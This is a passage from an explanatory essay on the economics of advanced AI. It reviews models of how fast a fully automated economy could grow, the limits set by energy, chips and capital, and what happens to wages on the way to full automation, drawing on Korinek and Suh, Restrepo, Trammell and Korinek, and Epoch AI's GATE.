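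These results are consistent with the weak-link formula, because weak links hold back growth only when an essential input is hard to reproduce, as human labor is. The calculation assumes that every industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions and can't replace steel, for example, with anything else. This is an even stricter assumption than σ = 0.3, but the economy still grows quickly because it can make more of every input.

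The calculation doesn't strictly require AGI either, because it depends mainly on automating manufacturing, construction, mining and utilities. Physical production could grow this fast while people still did all the teaching and nursing. Total output would grow more slowly if people spent much of their income on those services.

### How long the transition would take

The US economy is far from the fastest-growing mix. It has a lot of housing, shops and hospitals, and relatively few machine factories. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long it would take to change this, starting with a simple case. Investors put a fraction f of GDP into automated factories every year, and the factories reinvest everything they produce. If g is the rate at which these factories can grow by themselves and k is the capital needed for one dollar of annual output, they match the output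 of the entire old economy after

t = ln(1 + gk/f) / g

years. Because f is inside the logarithm, the amount invested matters less than one might expect. If investors put in 13 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on buildings, equipment and housing, output doubles in about five years. At 0.1 percent of GDP, it takes about twelve.

The detailed version follows 71 industries and assumes that a planner invests for the fastest possible growth without letting anyone's consumption fall. Machinery and metal production double within months, but energy production grows much more slowly because power plants need so much capital. With equipment running around the clock, energy output first doubles after 2.4 years and doubles again 1.4 years later. Construction delays and some growth in consumption lengthen the first doubling to about four or five years. If energy output is used as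 a measure of the whole economy, the economy grows by 15 to 19 percent a year during that first doubling, slightly below Cotra's minimum, and much faster afterward.

This scenario has more than 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight. The series compares this with a supply-chain study by Epoch AI, which found it plausible that factories could make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand suddenly surged. The two estimates are roughly consistent for the first few years.

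### Delays, energy and materials

Construction delays do more economic damage when the economy is growing fast. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. If the economy doubles every ten months, the materials in an unfinished factory could have more than doubled in value elsewhere during a two-year project. Even with delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the economy would double every year and a half at the fastest-growing mix of the two. That estimate doesn't account for consumption or costlier energy.

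Energy is a bigger problem. Building enough capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal instead would cause catastrophic climate change. At projected 2030 costs, an economy that ran entirely on solar power with four hours of battery storage would double in 1.5 years, compared with 0.9 years on fossil fuels. With nuclear power, it would double in 1.4 years. The solar figure is too optimistic because four hours of storage can't power a grid through a winter night, but mixing energy sources would help.

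Metals matter less. The series projects that, as ore quality falls, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines will need two to three times as much capital, which would barely affect growth. If all mining and drilling, including oil and gas, needed 20 times as much capital, the economy would take about four years to double.

The calculation shows that factories, mines and power plants could multiply quickly, but it leaves out permits, land disputes and trade restrictions. It also averages over suppliers that would be hard to replace. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, and doubling its output would probably be much harder than doubling that of an average electronics factory. Chips could therefore slow growth even though they make up a small part of the economy's capital. The series goes too far when it concludes that economists who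 expect slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen.

The estimate of four to five years for the first doubling also requires people to save and invest far more than they do now. Private investment is about 18 percent of US GDP. With savings of 30 percent and a one-year delay for all new capital, the first doubling would take almost seven years. Full automation makes very fast growth physically possible, but whether it happens within five years or twenty depends on decisions that the estimate assumes, including how much people save and invest.

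### How much capital the economy could add by 2030

The same question arises before full automation. In the 2030 scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, firms need more capital because AI runs on computers, and the supply of capital increases when its owners can earn more from it:

percentage increase in capital = ε × percentage increase in the rental rate

The rental rate is what a firm pays each year to use a dollar's worth of capital. Without AI it is 11.5 percent, of which 5 percentage points cover depreciation and 6.5 are the owner's return. Korinek and colleagues set ε at 3. Other research suggests a value of about 6 in the long run, but the economy would take decades to adjust fully. The table shows the extreme scenario at other values of ε.

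| Extreme scenario, start of 2030 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 6 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the path without AI | 21.3% | 32.4% | 37.2% | 43.3% |
| Capital above the path without AI | 33.5% | 56.3% | 67.1% | 82.2% |
| Owners' return | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |

AI has the same abilities and people use it equally often in every column, yet the gain in GDP is twice as large in the last column as in the first. Over the three and a half years from mid-2026, AI adds an average of about 5.5 percentage points a year to growth in the first column and about 10 in the last.

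We can check the formula for ε = 1. The owners' return rises from 6.5 to 10.3 percent, so the rental rate rises by 33 percent, from 11.5 to 15.3 percent. Capital also increases by about 33 percent.

Even this weak response would require about $11 trillion a year in additional investment, or roughly a third of GDP on top of normal investment. Capital in the model is worth 3.5 times annual GDP, or about $117 trillion at the start of 2030 without AI, and a third more would be about $39 trillion. At ε = 3, the additional investment would be about $19 trillion a year, around half of GDP. Korinek and colleagues don't calculate how much would remain for consumption. They allow for some of the money to come from abroad, but foreign factories would also have to produce the equipment. The 21 percent gain is therefore more believable than the 32 or 43 percent, but it may still be too high.

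The model has only one kind of capital, so a chip and an office building are equally easy to supply. Its results could be too low if firms can expand data centers faster than other capital, or too high if a chip shortage stops them from using the buildings and power they already have. Korinek and colleagues also warn that their model does not link the return on capital to economic growth, and that adding this link could raise the return substantially.

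### Chips and power

How soon computing power would limit an economy with AGI depends on how much each digital worker needs. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses an estimate that 10^15 operations per second are enough to match a human brain. A person works only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so replacing one takes 0.23 × 10^15 operations per second, averaged over the year. Bara puts the capacity of the world's AI chips in 2025 at 10^22 operations per second, which could then do the work of about 43 million people. Restrepo's figures gave 1,000 to 100,000 people, mostly because he used higher estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain.

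The same uncertainty affects the cost. A server with eight advanced chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, and draws about 12 kilowatts. If each server can replace 130 workers, then 770,000 servers, costing about $330 billion and drawing 9 gigawatts, could replace the roughly 100 million Americans in cognitive occupations. If a digital worker needed 100 times as much computation, which is within the range of published estimates, the servers would cost $33 trillion and use about twice as much electricity as the United States does now.

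Power is a small part of the cost of AI. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the $425,000 server costs about $8,400 a year, so an AI company could pay several times the usual price with little effect on its total costs. Building power plants and lines quickly enough is the harder problem. The slow growth of utilities in the transition model suggests that power could become a tighter limit than chips if chip production grows faster than the grid.

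If chips run short, AI may relieve the shortage only slowly. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* notes that designing chips is entirely virtual work while producing them is mostly physical, so AI could improve the designs long before it could build a chip factory. Meanwhile, AI companies have to divide their chips between customers, training and experiments, and a chip doing an accountant's work can't be used at the same time for research to improve AI. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, written in early 2025, quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that the Gemini project would go perhaps five times as fast with ten times as much compute.

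### GATE: a model that combines compute, automation and growth

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) attempts to combine these pieces in one model. Investment buys chips and pays for research that makes chips and algorithms more efficient. Some of the resulting compute goes into training, which increases the share of tasks AI can do, and the rest runs digital workers. Higher output pays for more investment. A planner chooses how much to invest at each stage to make people as well off as possible over time, but expanding too quickly raises the cost of new capital.

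Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year at around 50 to 70 percent automation. Growth is this fast even though tasks are weak links in the model. Its substitution parameter of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61. At that value, perfect automation of 30 percent of tasks could raise labor's combined output by 73 percent even if no displaced worker found another task. This one-time gain in the level of output is enough for several years of rapid growth if automation happens quickly, but it does not raise the growth rate permanently.

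Potlogea and Ho also tried a more cautious version in which AI developers capture only part of the benefits of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth was still 12 percent a year at 40 percent automation, and explosive growth began around full automation.

Some of the model's other results are hard to believe. In the default version, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The best investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate project. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but the model is at least as likely to be overestimating the benefits. Epoch AI does not treat the results as forecasts.

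In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their economics podcast, Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of such growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. They object that GATE uses an S-shaped curve with little evidence behind it to determine how much automation a given amount of compute produces. GATE also uses one value of σ for every pair of tasks, so trimming hedges can replace driving a bus as easily as any other task can. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI and praised its treatment of hardware and software, thinks many of its predictions could change if σ varied as AI improved. He also recommends studying new tasks and the harms that companies cause through AI research but don't pay for.

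The most serious problem with using *GATE* to forecast the interval is that it does not distinguish between cognitive and manual tasks. As Epoch AI acknowledges, AI in the model can replace all human labor without robots or other equipment. Automating a mason's job may take more computation than automating an accountant's, but it doesn't require a machine to lay the bricks. GATE also leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI, which would make growth faster. Still, its growth rates after AI has automated most cognitive work depend on automating manual work without building the robots to do it.

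## What happens to output and wages on the way to full automation

Over the past two centuries, wages have risen with output because people remained essential even as machines improved. On the way to full automation, wages and output could diverge, possibly years before AGI. Korinek and Suh (2024) trace both throughout the transition in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, which Korinek and colleagues use as one of the benchmarks for their extreme 2030 scenario.

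### A rising threshold of complexity

Korinek and Suh divide work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face. At this scale, even a new job such as prompt engineering is a new combination of old tasks.

The tasks differ in complexity, which Korinek and Suh measure by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain threshold, and the threshold rises exponentially, as computing power has. If there is a most complex human task, perhaps because the brain has limited computing power, the threshold eventually passes it and AGI arrives. People always have some tasks left if complexity has no upper limit, or if society reserves certain work for them, such as that of judges and priests.

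Every task is a weak link, with σ at 0.5. In a task that machines can do, one unit of capital does as much as one worker. Output is then

Y = 0.5 / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is capital and L is labor. This formula holds while K/L is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ), which means that labor is scarce and a worker earns more than a unit of capital does. Past that point, the remaining human tasks no longer need all the workers. Some of them go back to tasks that machines also do, where a worker is worth exactly one unit of capital, and output becomes

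Y = 0.5 × (K + L)

### Why wages can fall before full automation

The simulated economy starts with machines able to do 61 percent of tasks and with 4.6 units of capital per worker. The formulas give a wage of 1.40 at the start and 0.50 once labor stops being scarce, a fall of 64 percent. The table shows the effect of automation at two fixed levels of capital, calculated with the same formulas.

| Tasks machines can do | Output with initial capital | Wage with initial capital | Output with twice the capital | Wage with twice the capital |
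|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.46 |
| 70% | 1.19 | 0.83 | 1.63 | 1.56 |
| 80% | 1.31 | 0.44 | 2.14 | 1.19 |
| 90% | 1.31 | 0.36 | 2.39 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 1.31 | 0.36 | 2.39 | 0.36 |

Automation raises output by using plentiful capital for more tasks, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks. When the automated share of tasks rises from 61 to 80 percent, each remaining task gets about twice as many people, and the additional people add little. Wages rise at first because the gain in output outweighs the crowding, but eventually the crowding dominates and wages fall.

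More capital delays the fall in wages, so wages depend on whether saving keeps pace with automation. To keep labor scarce, the economy needs 4 units of capital per worker when machines can do 80 percent of tasks, 9 at 90 percent, 19 at 95 percent and 99 at 99 percent. If machines will be able to do every task by a fixed date, no amount of saving can keep up, and wages collapse before that date.

Wages can fall suddenly, even when the earlier trend points to a boom. In another of Korinek and Suh's examples, with 10 units of capital per worker and σ at 0.2, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then drop by about 85 percent before automation reaches 91 percent.

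It's unclear how close real economies are to the wage peak. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) also finds that wages first rise and then fall as automation lowers the labor share. Autor and Kausik estimate that the labor share is still above its wage-maximizing level in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries, so more automation should raise wages there. They attribute 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labor share. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, by contrast, the economy starts just past the peak, which at the initial level of capital occurs when machines can do about 58 percent of tasks. From there, wages rise only if capital grows fast enough.

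People will always have a comparative advantage in something, but this does not protect their wages. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, points out that comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade but not good terms. Horses still have a comparative advantage over people at some tasks, but the combustion engine made them much less valuable.

A collapse in labor income might not show up in average pay. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models jobs as bundles of tasks and finds that, near full automation, labor income can collapse because fewer jobs need a person, even if the remaining jobs pay as well as before. For example, suppose each job has ten tasks and needs a person unless machines can do all of them, and the tasks machines can do are spread randomly across jobs. When machines can do 80 percent of tasks, 89 percent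 of jobs still need a person. That share falls to 40 percent when machines can do 95 percent of tasks, and to less than 10 percent when they can do 99 percent.

### The four scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulate four paths. They base their dates for AGI on the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's statement in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Output | Wages |
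|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Grows by about 2% a year | Rise roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | Run out after 20 years | Growth climbs to 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out after 5 years | Growth takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many disappear within a few years, but some always remain | Grows fast at first, later in line with wages | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

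In the aggressive scenario, machines take over about 8 percent of all tasks each year. With the initial capital, labor stops being scarce and wages collapse once machines can do 82 percent of tasks, which takes 2.7 years. If the five years had begun with Hinton's statement, wages would have collapsed in 2026, which did not happen.

The bout of automation could describe AI that quickly learns most cognitive work and then stalls. Labor becomes plentiful because capital has had no time to catch up. Once capital catches up, the remaining human tasks are short of workers again and wages start to grow, but only after about six years at the low wage.

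In the two AGI scenarios, long-run growth depends on how much a unit of capital produces (0.5 a year), how fast it wears out (0.10), and how patient and how willing to postpone consumption people are (0.04 and 2):

growth = (0.5 − 0.10 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.18

This continuous rate compounds to just under 20 percent a year, almost Cotra's minimum for transformative AI. It requires people to save 56 percent of output, about three times the current US rate of private investment, so growth could be much slower in practice.

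None of the four scenarios includes technological progress other than automation. This omission affects wages because, after the collapse, they rise only as fast as general productivity. Productivity would have to reach 2.8 times its level to bring the wage back to 1.40, which would take 52 years at 2 percent growth a year but 11 years at 10 percent. When Korinek and Suh let machines do research as well, productivity growth accelerates and wages eventually rise too.

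### If some tasks always remain

An endless supply of human tasks is not enough to protect wages. In the simulated economy, capital can grow by at most 18 percent a year in the long run. The outcome depends on how fast machines take over the tasks that people still do:

- Up to 9 percent a year, faster automation is better for workers. Wages grow at twice the rate of automation, so they rise by 2 percent a year if machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks, and by 18 percent a year if they take over 9 percent.
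- Between 9 and 18 percent a year, capital can't keep up fully. Wages grow at twice the gap between 18 percent and the rate of automation. If machines take over 15 percent of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow by 6 percent.
- Above 18 percent a year, wages collapse to 0.50 and stay there, even though people always have something left that only they can do.

For the middle range, the paper states that the labor share approaches 100 percent. This seems to be a slip, because wages grow more slowly than output under its own formula, which pushes the labor share toward zero.

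These results suggest that a government could protect wages by slowing automation. In the baseline AGI scenario, a planner who wanted the fastest wage growth would leave automation alone until year 14 and hold it back after that. Wages would then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all of the output that full automation would have made possible.

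### Restrepo's two transitions

In Korinek and Suh's main model, existing capital can move to a new task as soon as machines can do it. Restrepo distinguishes knowing how to automate a task from having enough computing power to do so, and describes two extreme cases. In the first, compute is scarce, and firms know how to automate a task long before doing so is profitable. In the second, compute is plentiful and algorithms are the constraint, so firms automate each task as soon as someone discovers how.

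Restrepo illustrates both with one skill and three tasks but gives no numbers. Suppose, then, that 300 workers with the same skill do bookkeeping, design and repair. All three tasks are essential, with σ at 0.5:

output = 9 / (1/bookkeeping + 1/design + 1/repair)

Replacing one worker takes 1 unit of compute in bookkeeping, 4 in design and 16 in repair. Without computers, 100 people do each task, output is 300 and everyone earns 1.

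Now suppose people know how to automate all three tasks, but compute starts at zero and grows gradually.

| Compute | Output | Wage | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.00 | People do everything |
| 150 | 450 | 1.00 | The last bookkeeper changes jobs |
| 300 | 540 | 1.44 | Computers start doing design |
| 1,800 | 1,080 | 1.44 | The last designer changes jobs |
| 3,600 | 1,543 | 2.94 | Computers start doing repair |
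| 7,200 | 2,204 | 2.94 | People and computers both do repair |

While people and computers share a task, a worker's wage equals the cost of replacing them with compute. Once computers do all the bookkeeping, wages can rise again, because cheap bookkeeping makes design and repair more valuable. Computers start on design only when compute is cheap enough that replacing a designer costs no more than the designer's wage. Replacing a designer takes 4 units of compute. With 150 units available, each unit costs 1, so the replacement would cost 4, while the designer earns only 1. With 300 units, the price falls to 0.36 and the replacement costs 1.44, the same as the wage.

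In Restrepo's compute-limited case, total wages rise continuously. If the economy has many skills, though, a particular group's wages can fall while computers take over one of its tasks, because compute keeps getting cheaper as it spreads through the rest of the economy. Korinek and Suh find a similar dip when they assume that newly automated tasks require specialized capital such as compute. Wages fall while the new compute pushes people out of those tasks, then recover.

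In the algorithm-limited case, the economy has 7,200 units of compute from the start but doesn't know how to use them.

| Tasks people know how to automate | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1.00 |
| Bookkeeping | 668 | 2.20 |
| Bookkeeping and design | 1,964 | 4.76 |
| All three | 2,204 | 2.94 |

The economy ends up in the same place, but it moves in jumps. Automating bookkeeping and design raises wages because everyone can move to work that computers can't do. Just before the final discovery, all 300 people do repair, and they earn 4.76 because nothing can replace them. The final discovery makes them replaceable, and wages immediately drop by 38 percent.

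An earlier discovery can also lower wages if it adds little to output. If the economy had only 400 units of compute, learning to automate design would raise output by 1.3 percent and cut wages from 1.60 to 1.44.

### Can total wages end up lower than before AGI?

Restrepo argues that wages can't fall below their level before AGI. Suppose a representative 1 percent of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked exactly as people did before. They would produce 1 percent of the old economy's output. The rest of the economy would lose what they had been contributing, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If the zone produced more than that, the move would raise total output, but a competitive economy already produces as much as it can. The workers' wages must therefore be at least as high as before AGI. In the example, 300 people who ignored the computers could still earn 1 each,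 so the wage can fall from 4.76 to 2.94 but never below 1.

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages do fall, from 1.40 before AGI to 0.50 after full automation. The main reason for the disagreement is that the old economy in Restrepo's argument uses only human skill, while each worker in Korinek and Suh's also uses 4.6 units of capital. Before AGI, a worker with this capital produces 2.14, pays 0.73 to rent it (about 0.16 per unit) and keeps 1.40. After full automation, capital can do any task and rents for 0.50 per unit, so the same 4.6 units cost 2.30, more than the worker produces with them. Workers in a zone without AGI would have to use much less capital and could earn at most 0.50, the same as everyone else.

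If workers owned their capital, their total income would rise from 2.14 to 2.80, even without further saving. Society as a whole therefore gets richer in both models, and only their results for wages differ.

The final wage also depends on how much compute it takes to replace a worker. In the example, repair takes 16 units per worker, which is why the wage ends up at 2.94. If all three tasks took 1 unit per worker, the wage would end up at exactly 1. Korinek and Suh assume that the most complex task takes no more capital than the simplest once machines can do it, so in their model a worker can't keep a high wage by doing a task that takes more capital to automate.

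The price of capital could be better for workers than Korinek and Suh assume. Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot Arithmetic*, show that, under assumptions they consider plausible, new technology raises average wages if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods. This can't happen in Korinek and Suh's model, where a single good is used for both investment and consumption. Chips have become far cheaper, and robots may too. But the rent on capital also depends on interest rates. In the AGI scenarios capital earns 40 percent a year after depreciation, so machines would have to become much cheaper to offset that.

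Restrepo acknowledges that land and energy raise the same problem, because a zone without AGI would have to compete for them with the AGI economy. Suppose land rent takes 10 percent of the zone's output and the rest goes to wages. If rents rose tenfold and the zone couldn't use less land, rent would take all of its output. If the zone could substitute other inputs for land fairly easily (an elasticity of 1), wages would fall by 23 percent, and even a thousandfold rise in rents would lower them by only 54 percent.

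Korinek and Suh find a larger effect over time, because a fixed resource also limits how much capital is worth building. When they give such a resource 10 percent of income in the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years and labor stops being scarce after 25, although people never run out of tasks.

Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the sum of wages and rents would rise even if it didn't. The reply is stronger for energy than for land in places where people want to live, since people can build more power plants. Korinek thinks housing, energy and food may become more expensive relative to wages. Rising rents also don't help workers who own no land. The argument about the zone is valid, but it guarantees only what workers could earn after paying for capital, land and energy at the prices of an economy with AGI, and that could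 be well below today's wages.

### Would AGI's arrival show up in output?

In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, growth accelerates sharply before machines can do every task. Once labor stops being scarce, output is 0.5 × (K + L) however many tasks remain. In the aggressive scenario, the break in output comes about two years before AGI. The bout-of-automation scenario produces a similar break without ever reaching AGI. In year five, the two scenarios would be hard to tell apart from GDP alone, and it would not be clear until about year nine whether wages recovered.

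If compute is the constraint, AGI's arrival has no effect on output. In the first table of the example, AGI already exists in the top row, where output is still 300. Growth doesn't jump when computers reach the last task, repair, either. If compute doubled every year, output would grow by 43 percent both in the year before computers started doing repair and in the year after.

If algorithms are the constraint, output jumps with every discovery, and the size of the last jump, when AGI arrives, depends on how much compute is available. With 7,200 units of compute, AGI raises output by only 12 percent, less than either earlier discovery. With 72,000 units, it would multiply output by 5.4. Real firms would take years to adopt each discovery, so even a large jump would look more like a period of fast growth.

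If AGI arrived soon, compute would probably be scarce, because even by a low estimate of the compute needed to match a human brain, the world's AI chips in 2025 could have replaced only a small fraction of workers. A longer interval between transformative AI and AGI would allow more time to build chips, making AGI more likely to cause a visible break in the trend of output when it arrived.

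## How an economy grows once machines can do every task

If AI perfected tasks that make up 95 percent of costs, output would multiply by 3.6 at σ = 0.3, according to the weak-link formula. That equals 65 years of growth at 2 percent a year, but the gain happens only once. Afterward, growth depends on how fast people improve at the remaining tasks, a rate Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year.

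| Share of costs that AI automates perfectly | Output (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| 95% | 3.6 |
| 99% | 7.2 |
| 99.9% | 19 |
| 99.99% | 52 |
| 100% | No limit |

The first four rows show level effects, and growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent in all of them. The last row has no limit because the example makes machines infinitely productive. Real machines would have finite productivity, so output would be finite too, but people would no longer hold back its growth.

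In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky says the weakest point in his own case for a dramatic acceleration is the difference between the second row and the last. His argument works if AI can automate everything that scientific and technological progress requires, but AI may be able to automate only 99 percent of it.

### How the last task changes the economy

Much of this reasoning goes back to Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In the version of their task model that Trammell and Korinek present, all tasks are equally important. Machines can do a share b of them and people do the rest. If capital is plentiful, output is close to

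Y = L / (1 − b)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is labor. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so output quadruples whenever the share of tasks left to people halves. Capital doesn't appear in the formula because the economy already has more of it than people can keep up with.

If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 percent a year. Growth can stay at that rate indefinitely while people do fewer and fewer tasks. Automation alone therefore doesn't have to speed up growth, which fits the past 150 years fairly well.

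The formula stops working when b reaches 1, because it would require dividing by zero. If a machine can do as much of each task as a worker can, output becomes K + L, where K is the number of machines and L is the number of workers. Adding machines then always increases output, and the economy can use that output to build more machines.

### Automating production and automating research

Trammell and Korinek consider production and research separately, because automating one has very different effects from automating the other. Start with production. If machines can replace people in all of it, output is

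Y = mK + hL

where m is what one machine produces in a year and h is what one worker produces. As machines accumulate, the workers' part becomes negligible, and the economy grows at

growth = (share of output invested × m) − depreciation

With Korinek and Suh's numbers, this growth rate is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 18 percent a year, even if technology never improves again. This is the same rate as in their AGI scenarios. At that rate, output reaches 3.6 times its starting level in just under eight years. An economy that suddenly perfected 95 percent of its tasks would be richer until then but fall further and further behind afterward.

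If machines also became 2 percent more productive each year, growth would rise to 24 percent after 10 years and 32 percent after 20. It would keep rising but never become infinite. Trammell and Korinek show that, under the usual assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, they would save enough for growth to keep accelerating.

Land could stop the growth rate from rising. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) makes the common objection that AI can't create more land or natural resources. Trammell and Korinek include a fixed resource that always receives the same share of income. Long-run growth is then

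growth of output = growth of TFP / share of income going to whatever can't accumulate

Today, the inputs that investment cannot increase are mostly labor, which receives about two thirds of income, so TFP growth of 1 percent produces output growth of 1.5 percent. After full automation, land would be the only such input. If land received 5 percent of income, the same TFP growth would produce output growth of 20 percent, just enough to meet Cotra's standard for transformative AI. Growth would be steady, not accelerating, but about 13 times as fast as before.

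If the economy could not easily substitute other things for land, land's share of income would rise toward 100 percent and growth would eventually stop. Trammell and Korinek don't expect this in the foreseeable future. Less than 5 percent of income goes to natural resources, and that share isn't noticeably rising. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which it reaches the Earth as sunlight.

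Automating research raises long-run growth much less if production still needs people. More output would pay for more artificial researchers, but output would still depend on the number of workers. Using Bloom and co-authors' estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, Trammell and Korinek calculate that the long-run rate of technological progress would rise from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If population grew by 1 percent a year, the rate of progress would rise from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

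Growth could be much faster in the short run. If virtual researchers each needed only as much computation as one estimate gives for the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million of them, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. Research on this scale could bring machines that automate production sooner, so an economy with automated research and human production might not last long enough to settle at its low long-run growth rate.

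When machines do both jobs, each kind of automation strengthens the other. Better technology raises output, some of the output becomes capital, and the capital does more research. If output is proportional to K^a and the pace of research to K^c, growth heads for infinity when

c / (1 − a) > β

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that machines do all the research, so that c is 1, and that β is 3.1. The condition then holds once a is above 0.68. It is about a third today, so automated research alone is not enough. With full automation and a land share of 5 percent, a would be 0.95 and the left side would be 20, far above 3.1. Land would therefore not prevent an explosion if machines did the research too.

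This condition also allows an explosion while people still do some of the work, since 0.68 is well short of 1. But it assumes σ is 1, so no task is a weak link. With σ below 1, the tasks left to people limit growth more tightly as capital accumulates.

Some growth models include other limits that full automation might not remove. An inventor profits only until someone invents something better. If automated research made every invention obsolete within weeks, nobody would have much reason to fund the next one. Aghion and co-authors give an example in which automating part of research slows growth. Inventing something takes two stages, and AI speeds up only one. This shortens the time that success in the other stage stays profitable, so companies invest less in it. Governments or nonprofits could still fund the research, so this seems more like a reason for policy than a permanent limit.

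Full automation also doesn't require a sudden breakthrough in AI. Suppose a robot can do any job but costs $400,000 a year to run, while a worker costs $80,000. If wages grew by 2 percent a year and the robot's cost never fell, the robot would become cheaper than a worker after about 81 years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that an economy of this kind will probably arrive at some point, even if current data show no sign of it.

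### Restrepo's limit: compute and labor add together

Restrepo asks what happens in the very long run if the economy has AGI and its computing power grows without limit. His answer depends on the difference between bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, moving goods or doing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while everything else grows, without becoming exorbitantly expensive. Restrepo suggests this might include crafts, hospitality, judging and academic economics.

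He proves that computers eventually take part in all the bottleneck work. If people alone did some of it, that work would stay roughly fixed while everything else expanded, and moving some compute to it would raise output. People may keep some supplementary work for themselves, but this doesn't slow growth.

The earlier example of bookkeeping, design and repair shows how output changes. Replacing a worker takes 1 unit of compute in bookkeeping, 4 in design and 16 in repair. If only people can do repair, 300 workers can't produce more than 2,700 units of output, however many computers they have. Once computers can do repair too, each repair worker saves 16 units of compute for use elsewhere. The 300 workers are therefore equivalent to 300 × 16 = 4,800 units of compute, and when computers do some of every task,

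output = 0.184 × (compute + 4,800)

Once machines can do every task, production no longer requires both compute and labor. The two add together, and the ceiling of 2,700 no longer applies. The table shows what happens if compute grows by 20 percent a year.

| Compute | Output | Growth of output | Wages as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,200 | 2,204 | 12% | 40% |
| 72,000 | 14,106 | 19% | 6% |
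| 720,000 | 133,127 | 19.9% | 0.7% |

Output eventually grows as fast as compute. Each worker earns 2.94 in every row, but the labor share falls toward zero because everything else grows. This happens for any production function in which doubling all the inputs doubles output, so the long-run result doesn't depend on σ.

AGI could exist for decades before Restrepo's long-run growth rate became a good guide to actual growth. At his lower estimate of 10^16 operations per second for a brain, three billion workers are equivalent to 3 × 10^25 operations per second. For computers to supply nine times that much, the world would need about 270,000 times its current computing power. That would take 69 years if computing power grew by 20 percent a year, or 15 years if it doubled every ten months. Software that needed less computation than a brain would shorten that time.

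### Adding automated science

Restrepo then lets computers do science as well. Output is now multiplied by the level of technology, Z, which follows the same equation as the stock of ideas, with λ at 1:

growth of Z = scientific work / Z^β

Once computers have taken over science, scientific work grows as fast as compute. For Z to grow at a steady rate, Z^β has to grow just as fast, so the growth rate of technology is g/β, where g is the growth rate of compute. Output benefits both from more compute and from better technology:

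growth of output = g + g/β = g(1 + 1/β)

If compute grows by 20 percent a year and β is 3.1, technology improves by 6.5 percent a year and output grows by about 26 percent. Without automated science, technological progress would be limited by how fast a growing population could supply more scientists. If population grew by 1 percent a year, technology would improve by about 0.3 percent a year.

The economy must divide its compute between science and production. Output would grow by only 6.5 percent a year if all of it went to science, and by 20 percent if all of it went to production. Any fixed split that gives some to both eventually raises growth to 26 percent a year, but the split affects how much people can consume along the way. With Korinek and Suh's values for how people weigh the future, Restrepo's formula gives a best long-run share for science of about 11 percent. Science should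 get more than that at first if there is a backlog of discoveries to make.

### Why Restrepo finds no singularity

Output in this model grows at a constant 26 percent a year forever. Restrepo concludes that AGI in science doesn't necessarily cause a growth explosion, because that would require an explosion in compute. But he assumes, rather than shows, that compute grows at a constant rate whatever happens to the rest of the economy.

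In Trammell and Korinek's model of full automation, by contrast, the economy buys its machines with its own output. Adding this assumption to Restrepo's model would restore the acceleration. Suppose the economy spends a fixed share of output on compute, and this spending initially makes compute grow by 20 percent a year. Technology improves by 6.5 percent a year, so after about 11 years each unit of compute produces twice as much output. The same share of output then buys enough chips to make compute grow by 40 percent a year (ignoring wear), which speeds up technology. The disagreement about a singularity is therefore about whether the economy can keep turning extra output into extra compute.

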